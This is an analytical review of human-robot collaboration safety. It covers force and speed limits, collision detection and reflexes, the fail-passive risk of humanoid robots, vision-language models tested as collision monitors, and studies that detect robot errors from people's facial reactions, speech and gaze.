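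*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the rule into the controller so that the robot can respond before a violation occurs. The software predicts how close the person and the robot would come if the robot began an emergency stop now, and it restricts the robot's commands to keep that distance large enough. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration towards or away from the robot stays constant during the stop, whereas the classical method assumes constant speed. Both assumptions fail when someone trips or jerks a hand forward.

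### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the contact needed for a handover, as long as force and pressure stay below the thresholds for each part of the body. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues write in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that these thresholds draw on research into when people begin to feel pain.

To turn a force threshold into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring that must absorb the energy of the impact:

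v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = m_r·m_h / (m_r + m_h)

F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With illustrative values of 150 N for the force, 75,000 N/m for the stiffness, 5 kg for the arm and 0.6 kg for a hand, the arm may move at up to 0.75 m/s. The limit is this high because a free hand is light and the blow pushes it away. If the hand is flat on the bench and cannot recoil, it acts like a very large mass, and the limit drops to 0.24 m/s.

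The safe speed therefore depends on whether there is something behind the hand. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that a cobot typically runs at one constant speed, low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace, which lengthens every work cycle. It instead uses neural networks to locate people and lets the arm speed up when every part of their bodies is far enough away. This saves time, but the safety of the speed limit then depends on how accurately the network locates people's hands.

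### Detecting a collision and choosing a reflex

Many arms can detect contact without touch-sensitive skin. Sensors in each joint measure torque, the turning force on the joint. Software then calculates the torque that the current movement ought to require, given the arm's mass, acceleration, gravity and friction. Whatever remains must come from outside:

external torque = measured torque − modelled torque

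Suppose the model predicts 20 N·m at one joint and the sensor reads 26 N·m. The extra 6 N·m could come from a 12 N force applied half a metre from the joint. With several joints, the software uses the arm's geometry to convert the differences into a force at the gripper. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a seven-jointed Franka arm. Because the method expresses every contact as a force at the gripper, a blow from the arm's elbow would give a misleading result.

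The model also has to include the weight of whatever the arm is carrying. Plahl and colleagues' estimates were off by a few newtons throughout because their model left out the weight of the gripper and the light object it sometimes held. A designer can set the alarm threshold above such errors, but the arm will then miss light contacts. A heavier load missing from the model could hide a real collision or look like one.

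Once the software detects a collision, the robot must respond. Vorndamme and colleagues distinguish the sudden impact from the slower pressing that may follow. The impact ends before the controller can reduce its force, which depends mainly on the arm's speed and effective mass. But most real injuries, and especially deaths, come from the work the force does on the body during the slower phase, when the controller still has time to respond.

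Stopping is the only response that the standards recognise. It is a good choice if the arm has bumped a worker's free hand, because she can move away and the arm can resume its path, but if her hand is between the arm and the bench, a stopped arm keeps it there. For this case, Vorndamme and colleagues propose a "zero-g" reflex, in which the motors support only the arm's own weight so that she can push it away. The arm could also free her by pulling away itself, but it might hit another part of her body. They also combine reflexes, so that an arm holding an open container, for example, can let a person push it freely while keeping the container upright.

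Vorndamme and colleagues' software chooses the robot's reflex to a collision based on five kinds of information: the task, the object in the gripper, the type of collision, the state of the person, and any hazardous objects nearby. The person's state includes whether they meant to touch the robot, whether they are free to move and how experienced they are. Before the robot goes into service, engineers list the combinations that could arise in its task and run reference experiments to measure effects such as the clamping force that remains after each reflex. During operation, the software picks a reflex that passed the tests for the current combination. Vorndamme and colleagues tried this with ten reflexes in a shared pick-and-place task.

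The scheme's assumptions include one robot, one person and at most one unexpected contact at a time. The software also needs information on whether the contact was intentional and whether the person is trapped, and Vorndamme and colleagues concede that some cases call for perception beyond the state of the art. They exclude collisions that result from the person's own reaction, such as recoiling from the arm into a shelf, because the robot does not directly control them. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of reflexes, but people who work near robots do recoil from them.

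### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The last resort with a fixed arm is to cut the power and let the brakes hold it in place. A walking humanoid would fall over if its power were cut. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, because safety engineers assume that a machine without power is harmless. A humanoid is safe only while its software keeps it balanced, and the command to stop may arrive when it has one foot in the air.

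To test the limits of existing methods, Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid moved a one-inch cube between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side. If anyone crossed it, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to come to a balanced standstill, and the robot could not restart until an operator confirmed that the cell was clear.

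The sensing and decision stages of a comparable Siemens emergency stop have a calculated rate of about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Ding and colleagues could not give such a rate for the last stage, in which the humanoid receives the command and stays upright. That stage depends on the robot's own balancing software, which runs alongside the command receiver on a computer with no safety rating. They therefore do not claim that the complete system meets the standard.

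No existing ISO standard closes the gap. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings. ISO is now drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It has reached the committee draft stage, and a second part will cover the robots' installation. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in 2028. The standard will still exclude homes and public places.

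China is preparing its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the country already has more than 400 humanoid models and describes a draft plan to produce the standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on projects for several mandatory standards, including one for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety. A proposed ethics standard would require a user's active consent before intimate physical contact. These are proposals to write standards, so they do not yet set force or distance limits.

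Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to work outside cages within 18 months, which would be slightly before the ISO standard is due. Agility Robotics unveiled one such robot, Digit 5, in September 2026. It monitors its surroundings for people and can move out of the way, stop or lower itself into a seated position. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling is a sensible way to address the fail-passive gap, since a robot near the floor has less far to fall if it loses power. But the robot must detect the person and get down in time, and a promotional video is poor evidence of how reliably it can do so.

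### Recordings of staged collisions

Recordings of dangerous situations are scarce, so Plahl and colleagues produced the LiHRA dataset. It covers three activities, in which a person takes boxes from a robot arm, polishes boxes that the arm holds up, or stands nearby while it works. The person performed a safe version of each activity and a dangerous one that ended in a staged collision. They were told to behave as if the robot had hit them by accident.

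A LiDAR scanner, which maps a scene in three dimensions with laser pulses, recorded 4,431 labelled frames from 13 m away. Trackers on the person's head, hands and shoulders recorded their position, and the robot arm supplied its joint positions, speeds and torques. At about ten frames per second, the dataset lasts roughly seven minutes and contains three collisions.

Plahl and colleagues then used the joint-torque method to estimate the force in each scenario. The collision during the handover produced a pronounced peak. The other two collisions produced less distinct peaks, because the arm's compliant controller absorbed part of the impact and the arm stopped before the force became high. Smaller peaks also appeared when the person touched the arm on purpose and when the arm picked up a box or brushed the table. Force alone therefore distinguishes a hard collision from ordinary work, but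 it does not reliably distinguish a mild collision from a deliberate touch. Three collisions are also too few to calculate a useful detection rate.

The dataset also includes results from a method that estimates risk before contact. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis et al., 2025) uses a distance score that is 0 when the person is beyond the robot's reach and rises to 1 at a minimum safe distance. An adjustable parameter controls how steeply it rises. The minimum must be at least the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time, which is 15 cm for the arm in the earlier example. That lower bound leaves out the distance the person walks, which made up two thirds of the 0.97 m. A designer who used the lower bound as the minimum would get the highest risk score far too late for someone walking towards the arm.

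LiHRA is still useful because it pairs measured forces with body positions in real collisions. But the collisions were planned and the person expected them, so the recordings are better suited to testing whether software can detect contact than to studying how people react when a robot surprises them.

### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

Most monitors are ordinary software, and testing can cover only some of the situations that may arise. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program.

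The monitor receives the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, its operating mode, and whether a person is present or an emergency signal is on. It compares the measurements with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels. Distance sets the initial level. Excessive speed raises it to at least "warning", excessive force to at least "danger", and an emergency signal to "emergency". Each level has one response:

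| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems about the monitor: it always chooses a response that its safety policy permits at the assessed level of risk, it lets the robot continue normally only if that level is "safe", and it always chooses the mildest permitted response. The proofs hold for every possible combination of readings and thresholds, which testing could not establish. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven invented situations, from an empty workspace to an emergency, and it responded as intended in all of them.

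These guarantees cover only how the monitor responds to the readings it receives. Rashid leaves the collection of sensor data outside the proof and makes whoever installs the monitor responsible for choosing suitable thresholds. Suppose the worker's back hides her hand from the camera, and the software reports a distance of 1.2 m when the hand is 10 cm from the gripper. If 1.2 m counts as safe, the monitor lets the arm continue without violating any of the three theorems. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or live data.

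The monitor can choose the mildest response only from those listed in its policy. When the force is too high, it orders a protective stop, which may be the wrong response if a hand is trapped against the bench. The policy doesn't include letting the arm go slack or backing it away. The monitor also evaluates each set of readings separately, so it treats a person at 80 cm the same whether they are approaching or leaving. Rashid plans to add prediction and account for changes over time, which would require new proofs.

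### Vision-language models as safety monitors

A vision-language model takes images and a question and answers in words. Such a model could in principle recognise hazards that no engineer had listed, which makes it attractive as a scene monitor. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether these models can make a more basic judgement about whether a robot has hit something or is about to.

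Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, contains 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged Spot robot with an arm shares indoor spaces with a virtual person. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers do not depend on anyone's opinion. Wang and colleagues drew 450 short clips for each of two tasks and showed the models three moments from each clip. One task was to decide whether the robot was safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. The other was to warn of a collision up to about a second ahead. Some of the safe clips were near misses, in which the robot and the person came within 1.5 m of each other.

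The table gives the results when the judges could see ordinary colour images from all four cameras, two on the robot's side and two on the person's.

| Judge | Macro-F1, current contact | Macro-F1, early warning | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 34% |
| One human expert | 0.74 | 0.75 | 22% |

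The highest score for any model with any type of image was 0.56, from GPT-5.5. The highest early-warning score was 0.51, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with colour-coded depth images from two cameras. A monitor that always answered "safe" would score 0.17. These models were current in May 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones, so the scores may well understate what today's models can do.

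The false alarms would cause the most trouble in daily use. At this rate, GPT-5.5 would give about 74 false alarms if a worker passed close to the robot 100 times in a shift without a collision. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, gave fewer false alarms but had the lowest macro-F1 on both tasks. It seems to have raised alarms less readily rather than recognised danger better. Giving the models an overhead map of the scene cut the false alarm rate to between 6 and 34 per cent, but made all three worse at recognising contact that was already happening.

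The human score also needs some caution because it comes from one expert, who judged only some of the clips with all four cameras, after practising on the two-camera version. The expert's false-alarm rate on near misses was higher with two cameras, at 47 per cent, so some of the difficulty lies in the images, which do not always show the robot's whole body.

The models were worst at detecting collisions with furniture or walls, recognising 21 per cent of them on average, compared with 39 per cent of collisions with the person. In one example, a wall filled the view of the camera on the gripper, but the model discounted the collision because the robot's body was behind the camera. When a collision with the surroundings was imminent, about half of the models' mistakes were warnings about the person instead. Missing these collisions can also endanger people, because a robot that pushes over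 a shelf can injure someone without touching them.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real mobile robot among walking people. The recordings contained no collisions, so the task was to classify whether the robot was within a metre of someone. The model was right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, and gave a false alarm on 10 of 12 near misses. Its answers nearly always agreed with its own distance estimates, but those estimates were poor. A laser scanner measures distance directly, but TouchSafeBench did not include one for comparison. For now, it makes sense to measure distance with a scanner and use a vision-language model, if at all, to identify objects in the scene.

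### Hazards outside the measurements

A scene monitor can respond only to what its designers chose to measure. Rashid's monitor has no input for temperature, so it would class handing over a hot bracket as safe if the distance, speed and force were within limits. Vorndamme and colleagues include sharp edges and hot liquids, but someone must first specify in the software that these hazards are present.

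Other injuries build up without any single violation, as when a worker strains her neck by ducking under the same robot arm 500 times a day. The force limits do not cover the movements people make when a robot startles them, and a robot can startle people even at speeds that would be safe on impact.

In a few cases, a scene monitor could even respond to a person's alarm as if the danger had decreased. Suppose the robot bumps a shelf, and a worker sees it start to tip and jumps back. A monitor that measures only the distance between her and the robot will detect a larger gap and may let the robot speed up.

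## Laboratory experiments with live robots that read faces, speech and gaze

A worker at the bench may notice a hazard, such as a hot bracket or a tipping shelf, that a scene monitor's inputs don't capture. To test whether software could use people's reactions, researchers have had robots make staged errors in front of volunteers. An early workshop paper, *Gaze for error detection during human-robot shared manipulation* (2018), proposed using gaze to detect errors, because people controlling a robot looked around differently when something unexpected happened. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) used facial reactions in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*.

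Their software measured 17 action units, coded movements of single facial muscle groups, three times a second. A small neural network classified each measurement as "error" or "no error" and weighted the result by its confidence. The software gave an alarm when the weighted results from the past 3.67 seconds added up to at least six, which takes about two seconds of clear reaction. The researchers trained the network on 19 people who had watched a robot arm drop a box of pasta. When five other people watched the arm sort plastic pipes, the software detected 11 of the arm's 15 errors. The root-mean-square delay, an average that gives long delays extra weight, was 5.98 seconds.

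### A robot that pauses and asks

For their 2025 study, *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, the same researchers connected a detector of this kind to a robot that acted on its alarms. The system works in six steps:

1. A classifier checks the last four seconds of the user's action units for a sustained reaction.
2. A language model judges whether the user's speech suggests an error.
3. If these signals point to an error, the software checks that the robot has moved within the last three seconds.
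4. The robot pauses.
5. It asks the user a neutral question about how the task is going.
6. The facial threshold rises for a while if the user says all is well.

A language model suits the second step because people rarely use set phrases to point out an error. "That's the wrong one" and "now what?" both suggest a problem, but a keyword list would probably miss the second phrase.

The third step removes reactions that have nothing to do with the robot, such as a laugh at a text message while the arm is idle, but it could also remove reactions to danger. If the arm has come to rest on a worker's hand, the system ignores her grimace once three seconds have passed since the arm last moved, and she has to report the problem herself.

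The question in the fifth step is useful because a reaction can show that something is wrong without showing what. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) tested how people respond when a robot says that something may be wrong but not what. In the study, 54 participants worked with a one-armed robot called TIAGo to solve Tangram puzzles, fitting flat shapes into a silhouette. In three of the six puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards it carried on in silence, said that something might have gone wrong and invited the participant to fix it, or explained what had happened.

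After a wrong placement or a failed grasp, participants trusted the robot more if it gave the vague apology than if it said nothing. They did not trust it significantly more when it gave the exact explanation and corrected its mistake than when it gave the vague apology. After a freeze, trust did not differ significantly between the three responses. A robot that relies on people's reactions can therefore ask for help before it has diagnosed the problem, apparently without losing much trust.

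### How much the reactions contributed

Of the 28 people in the trial of the 2025 system, 14 worked with the full system and 14 worked with a robot that registered an error only when they reported it.

| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, reactions and reports | 8.98 s | 4.78 s |
| Mean delay, reports alone | 11.22 s | 6.74 s |
| Errors the full system caught from reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |

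The full system was about two seconds faster in both tasks. But users still reported the errors that their reactions did not reveal, which made up more than 60 per cent of the errors in the assembly task.

The reactions also probably don't account for the whole gain. If the overall average in assembly gives every error equal weight, and detections from reactions took 7.70 seconds, the errors that users in this group reported must have taken about 9.8 seconds to detect, compared with 11.22 seconds in the other group. Roughly 40 per cent of the gain would then have come from quicker reports. In packing, the reactions were no faster than the reports, so they can hardly explain the improvement there. Perhaps a robot that asks how things are going encourages people to speak up. With only fourteen people in each group, one group may also have been more talkative.

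These figures don't include false alarms, in which the robot paused and asked its question when it had done nothing wrong. As a rough guide, the facial detector in the 2022 study's pipe-sorting task gave 0.4 false alarms per trial, or six in about 23 minutes. At that rate, a worker would have to answer about 120 unnecessary questions in an eight-hour shift, although the adaptive threshold should reduce the number.

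Every false alarm in the 2022 study came from a reaction to something the robot had done correctly. For example, participants reacted when it put an object in the right place, and showed relief when it worked properly after an error. The check for recent movement would not remove these alarms, because the robot had just moved. The question would remove them, but it would cause an interruption.

*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a medical setting. A robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds a hospital's emergency drugs and equipment, used sound and lights to guide 41 people to the items they needed, while hidden operators made it fail in some trials. Participants mostly associated its failures with confusion, annoyance and frustration, and its successes with relief, confidence and surprise. Software that treats surprise as a sign of error could therefore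 raise a false alarm when a robot gets something right.

People also differ in how visibly they react to robot errors. Of the 23 people who watched the pasta box fall, two did not visibly react and two reacted to nearly everything the robot did. Stiber and colleagues left these four out of the training data. The detector caught the error for all 19 others but missed it for the two who had not reacted. For the two who reacted to nearly everything, it gave two false alarms per trial. Personal calibration may help. After the researchers retrained the detector on one trial from each person in the pipe-sorting task, its detection delay fell by 0.74 seconds.

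### Errors that people notice but do not show

Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, looked for reactions to much milder errors. Forty people each had six scripted conversations about recipes with a social robot called Furhat, which has a projected face. Furhat interrupted them, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant comments. After replying to each remark, participants pressed a button to record whether it had been a mistake, so the researchers knew which remarks users considered mistakes as well as which were scripted as mistakes. Participants marked 27 per cent of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

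Software that analysed video of the participants could not identify those exchanges. The best model had an AUC of 0.48. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen mistake higher than a randomly chosen ordinary exchange, so guessing would give 0.5. The same approach reached 0.78 on short online clips of people who looked unmistakably confused, but the participants seldom showed such obvious expressions.

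People who watched the recordings did little better. Seventeen raters each judged 20 silent clips and were right 56 per cent of the time. Since 14 of the clips contained no mistake, a rater who answered "no mistake" every time would have scored 70 per cent. The raters recognised only half of the mistakes, and they agreed with each other no more than they would have by chance.

The conditions may have made the task unusually hard. The clips had no sound, so neither the software nor the raters had access to spoken reactions such as "what?". The participants probably expected mistakes, and the mistakes had no consequences for them. Janssens and colleagues also wonder whether the button reduced participants' need to respond in other ways. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people's faces will show what they have noticed.

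The type of error is one likely reason that faces worked for the pasta box but failed here. A box that falls from a gripper is sudden and visible, and participants rated it 4.9 out of 7 for severity, whereas an irrelevant remark about a recipe is easy to ignore. The two studies also used different standards. In the 2022 study, human coders marked each visible reaction to an error, and an alarm counted as correct if it overlapped with one. Janssens and colleagues instead compared the software's answers with the users' own judgements, which include errors that people noticed without showing it. Their standard is the better test for a safety monitor, because a hazard can still injure someone who notices it without visibly reacting.

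Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to treat social cues as signals that correlate with failure rather than look for intrinsic meaning in them. The Furhat conversations suggest that the correlation depends on the task. A detector that works well beside a packing robot would need new testing before anyone relied on it elsewhere.

### Where people look

Gaze might be more dependable than facial expression, because people need to look at a robot to work out what it is doing. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025), in *Gazing at Failure*, had 27 people wear eye-tracking glasses while they solved four Tangram puzzles with a TIAGo robot. The robot made one staged error in each puzzle. It either froze for 15 seconds or put a piece in the wrong place, waited five seconds and then moved it to the right one.

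When the robot froze, participants looked at its head and torso more often and for a larger share of the time. When it misplaced a piece, the shares of time they spent looking at its body, its gripper and the puzzle did not differ significantly from normal, but they looked back and forth between the gripper and the puzzle more than usual. The sequence of their glances was more predictable (lower transition entropy) than normal during both kinds of error, and most predictable when the robot misplaced a piece. In principle, a monitor could use these patterns to tell a stalled robot from one that is doing the wrong thing.

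The total number of gaze shifts also rose during both kinds of error, but the researchers counted shifts over the robot's whole turn, which the errors made 15 to 16.5 seconds longer. Someone who kept looking around at the usual rate would also have made more shifts. The changes in gaze shares and entropy are better evidence because these measures do not automatically increase with time.

Participants' gaze also showed where a misplaced piece belonged, which a robot could use to correct itself. While the robot was putting a piece in the wrong place, participants glanced at the right place about 15 times on average, compared with about three times during a freeze. But this cue weakened quickly. In the first puzzle, participants spent 47 per cent of their puzzle-viewing time looking at the right place, but by the fourth they spent 22 per cent. Each puzzle took about three minutes, so in a workplace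 the cue could weaken by half well within the first hour of a shift.

In a further analysis, *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (Tabatabaei, 2025) used gaze recordings from 26 people to train classifiers, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. When the classifiers were given the start of an error, they were right about 90 per cent of the time for freezes and 80 per cent for misplaced pieces. When they had to find errors themselves by classifying a continuous recording in short windows, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent.

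The lower figure is the one that matters for a monitor, because a robot that could already detect when its error began would not need to track people's gaze. If the software correctly classified 60 per cent of uneventful five-second windows, it would give nearly five false alarms a minute. At this accuracy, gaze could at most support another signal, such as speech.

The puzzle experiment also complicates the case for a robot that comments on its own errors, because participants felt less relaxed when the robot apologised. Since it always corrected the error, Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that those who heard no apology may not have realised anything had gone wrong. The apology caused needless worry over a misplaced puzzle piece, but a less relaxed user might be safer when there is a real hazard.

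### Harmless errors and slow hazards

The researchers chose errors that could not hurt anyone. Tabatabaei and colleagues selected their three failures for "the absence of any potential harm" to the user or the object. In the gaze experiment, the researchers also slowed the arm, and an experimenter sat beside it with an emergency button. The detection rates therefore apply to harmless errors and may not carry over to unsafe behaviour.

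A real hazard would probably provoke a stronger reaction, but a strong reaction can be harder to record. When neither camera had a clear view of the face, the 2022 software entered zero for every action unit, as it would for a face at rest. A worker who ducked or turned away from the arm might therefore be recorded as not reacting. A hand in front of the face also hid the action units, and lowering the hand could cause a false alarm.

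In the 2022 study, the errors closest to a hazard were the arm dropping an object or hitting the sorting bin. The delay for these physical errors was 2.17 seconds, compared with 8.48 seconds when the arm missed an object it should have picked up. This fits the earlier finding that people respond faster to more severe errors, but there were only five physical errors and the software missed two of them. Such a delay would be too long to prevent a sudden collision, but it would let the robot pick up what it dropped or avoid packing a second wrong item.

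Delays of several seconds matter less for the slowly tightening grip and the repeated near miss described earlier. Suppose a gripper has caught a worker's hand and squeezes 10 N harder every second. The force would take 15 seconds to reach 150 N, and a monitor with a nine-second delay would stop the gripper at 90 N. The worker would no doubt shout well before then, and the speech detector could pick that up.

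People can also react before an error is complete. In the pipe-sorting task, some errors began with a visibly wrong movement, such as an arm heading for the wrong bin. One participant reacted so early to a sorting error that the software raised an alarm before the human coders were certain an error was under way. But on average, people's reactions to these gradual errors began 0.03 seconds before the coders were certain, with a standard deviation of 2.38 seconds. Some people reacted seconds early and others seconds late, so a designer could not count on an early warning.

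If an arm passes too close to someone's head every 20 seconds, a nine-second delay leaves time to change its path before the next pass, and the monitor has several chances to detect a reaction. If it detected a reaction to 38.5 per cent of passes, the share of errors detected from reactions in the assembly task, and each pass were an independent chance, it would detect at least one reaction in the first three passes about 77 per cent of the time. The true figure is likely lower, because a person who hides her reaction to the first pass may well hide it again.

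Reactions also change as a fault recurs. Batra and colleagues found that people became less confused and more frustrated with repeated failures. A detector trained on confused faces could therefore become less sensitive as the fault persisted, while one trained on frustration might miss the first few occurrences. Tabatabaei and colleagues found that a second failure of the same kind reduced the robot's perceived intelligence less than a second failure of a different kind. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust did not differ significantly at either point. This is weak evidence that people get used to a familiar fault, as they seemed to with Laundrobot.

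*Signal or 'Noise'* points out that most laboratory studies have observed one person in a single session, so it is unclear how far such changes go over a working day. Because a robot may get its clearest warning on the first pass, it should record which movement came just before the person's reaction and change that movement straight away, without waiting for a second reaction.

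## Datasets and competitions built on people watching robot failures

Experiments with live robots yield few reactions for the effort involved. The 2025 trial by Stiber and colleagues, for example, had only 28 participants. An easier method is to show people clips of failures while a camera records their faces. A model then predicts from the face recording alone whether the clip showed a failure. Because every viewer sees the same failures, researchers can release the recordings for others to test competing models on.

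### Faces in front of a webcam

Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023), in *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, recorded people's reactions by webcam as they watched 46 internet video clips on their own computers. In 40 clips a person or a robot fails at something, and in the other six, the control clips, the task goes well. The researchers left out violent and staged clips. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. After each clip, participants described what they had seen and rated how far they agreed that the task had succeeded.

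The researchers recruited 109 people and kept 54, after removing those who had watched too few clips or whose recordings were unusable. These 54 supplied 2,452 recordings. A version released for a competition in 2026 contains 1,645 recordings from 45 people, about seven hours of video.

The reactions varied widely. Some viewers laughed at a failure that worried others, and some never reacted at all. When a failure was easy to predict, as when a robot rocked back and forth before falling over, some viewers' faces changed before it happened.

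To train a model, the researchers had to label each frame of video as "reaction" or "neutral", and they tried three ways of labelling. They then tested BADNet, a small neural network that classified one frame at a time.

| How the researchers labelled frames | F1, people seen in training | Score, new people |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, according to when the viewer visibly reacted | 95% | No better than chance (50%) |
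| By clip, with every frame a "reaction" if the clip showed a failure | 95% | 64% on average |
| By time, with frames after the moment of failure a "reaction" | 90% | No better than chance (50%) |

Each labelling method has a weakness. Labelling by hand leaves out people who notice a failure without showing it. Labelling by clip treats a blank face as a reaction to failure. Labelling by time treats a viewer as neutral if she winces before the failure, while the robot is still rocking, even though that early reaction would give the robot time to act.

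The gap between the two columns of scores matters more than the choice of label. For the higher scores, BADNet was trained on three quarters of the data and tested on the rest, which came from the same people. Successive frames of a webcam video are nearly identical, so the network may have relied partly on the person, posture and lighting instead of the expression, and those cues would not help with someone new. The 64 per cent score is an average over only four new people, one of whom reached 86 per cent, and it comes from the six control clips and six failures chosen because they unfolded gradually.

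### Clips that stop before the outcome

A monitor that recognises people's alarm before a robot makes a mistake would be far more useful than one that reacts afterwards. Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Idea, Right?*, looked for such anticipatory reactions. They showed people 30 clips, averaging about ten seconds, that stopped before the outcome. One stopped as someone swung on a rope towards a tree branch. Viewers predicted whether the situation would end "well" or "poorly", then watched the rest. Pilot tests had shown that people took both possibilities seriously only after seeing both kinds of ending. The final dataset, called Bad Idea, covers 29 people.

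The label on each recording is the viewer's own prediction. This makes sense for a study of faces, since a person who wrongly expects a crash may wince just as hard as one who is right. But viewers' answers may not match what they felt. In the pilots, a viewer might expect a person on a high building to be hurt and still answer "well", reasoning that nobody would have released the video if the person had been hurt.

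Of 17 facial action units, 12 were significantly more active on average when viewers expected a bad outcome, including those for lowering the brow, wrinkling the nose and dropping the jaw. However, the comparison seems to have pooled all the frames, and with about 77,000 frames even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

A monitor needs a difference large enough to classify one person at one moment, and the models did this poorly. The best models of each type were right 51 to 55 per cent of the time on people outside the training data. When the researchers kept only the 14 most visibly reactive viewers, accuracy rose to 58 to 60 per cent. This supports the idea that unreactive faces were part of the problem, but a robot in a shared space will also encounter unexpressive people. Even the expressive viewers yawned, sneezed and put their hands to their faces, and reactions faded as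 the session went on.

### Three rounds of ERR@HRI

ERR@HRI, a series of competitions in detecting robot errors from human behaviour, later used both datasets. The organisers release labelled recordings for training, withhold the labels of a separate test set, and rank the models that teams submit. Withholding the labels prevents the common practice of trying many models and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data, which makes results look better than they are. Teams can still make up to three attempts at the test set.

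The first two rounds of the ERR@HRI challenge used recordings of people talking with robots, not of people watching clips. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) provided a shared dataset for comparing models, recorded from 23 people who met with a robotic well-being coach over four weeks. Teams had to detect the robot's mistakes, the user's awkwardness and "interaction ruptures". Pramanick and Rossi (2024), who entered a model for ruptures, explain that a robot can easily detect some ruptures, such as its own failure to reply, but must analyse the person's behaviour to detect subtler ones. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, a team from Ghent, reported promising results from three of their approaches, but found that the small dataset and its coarse, unevenly distributed labels were significant obstacles.

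The 2025 round, described in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), added a distinction between two kinds of error. A system-perspective error occurs when the robot departs from its design, for example by interrupting the user. A user-perspective error occurs when the person visibly tries to cut in and correct the robot, even if the robot worked as designed. In nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 users and a social robot or a voice assistant, human coders found 414 system-perspective errors, not all of which drew a reaction from users, and 224 user-perspective errors.

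This round also tested models on continuous recordings, since a robot would have to detect errors in a continuous stream. The organisers' baseline, a simple model that teams had to beat, caught 40 per cent of system errors and gave 163 false alarms. The test set was 20 conversations, or about three hours assuming average length, so a false alarm came roughly every 70 seconds. For errors from the user's perspective, the baseline caught 29 per cent and gave 97 false alarms.

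Its accuracy in detecting these user errors in three-second stretches was nevertheless 97 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of stretches contained such an error, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been about as accurate. Two teams beat the baseline on both kinds of error.

The 2026 round, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used the two sets of webcam recordings. Earlier teams had received only measurements extracted from the video and sound, such as action units and loudness, but teams in this round received the raw images, with their bad lighting and odd camera angles. In one track, teams predicted whether a viewer was watching a failure or a control clip. In another, which added anticipation to the challenge, they predicted whether a viewer expected a good or a bad outcome. An optional track tested models trained on one dataset with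 the other. In the first two tracks, nobody in the test set appeared in the training data.

Nine teams signed up and three submitted valid models. Parreira and colleagues report that each of the three beat the baseline in at least one track, but do not publish the teams' scores. The scores matter because the baselines were so weak that a model could beat one and still be useless as a monitor.

### Why a score of 0.502 is weak

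The baseline for recognising failure clips had a macro-F1 of 0.502. On a scale from 0 to 1 that may look like a halfway result, but the test set was very unbalanced. It held 326 recordings, 283 of people watching failures (86.8 per cent) and 43 of people watching control clips. A model that ignored the video and always answered "failure" would get these scores:

- for failures, 2 × 283 / (2 × 283 + 43), or 0.93
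- for controls, 0, because it would never identify one
- macro-F1, the average of the two, about 0.46

The baseline scored about 0.50, only 0.04 better than giving the same answer for every recording. A model that answered "failure" at random for 87 per cent of the recordings would have about the same expected score.

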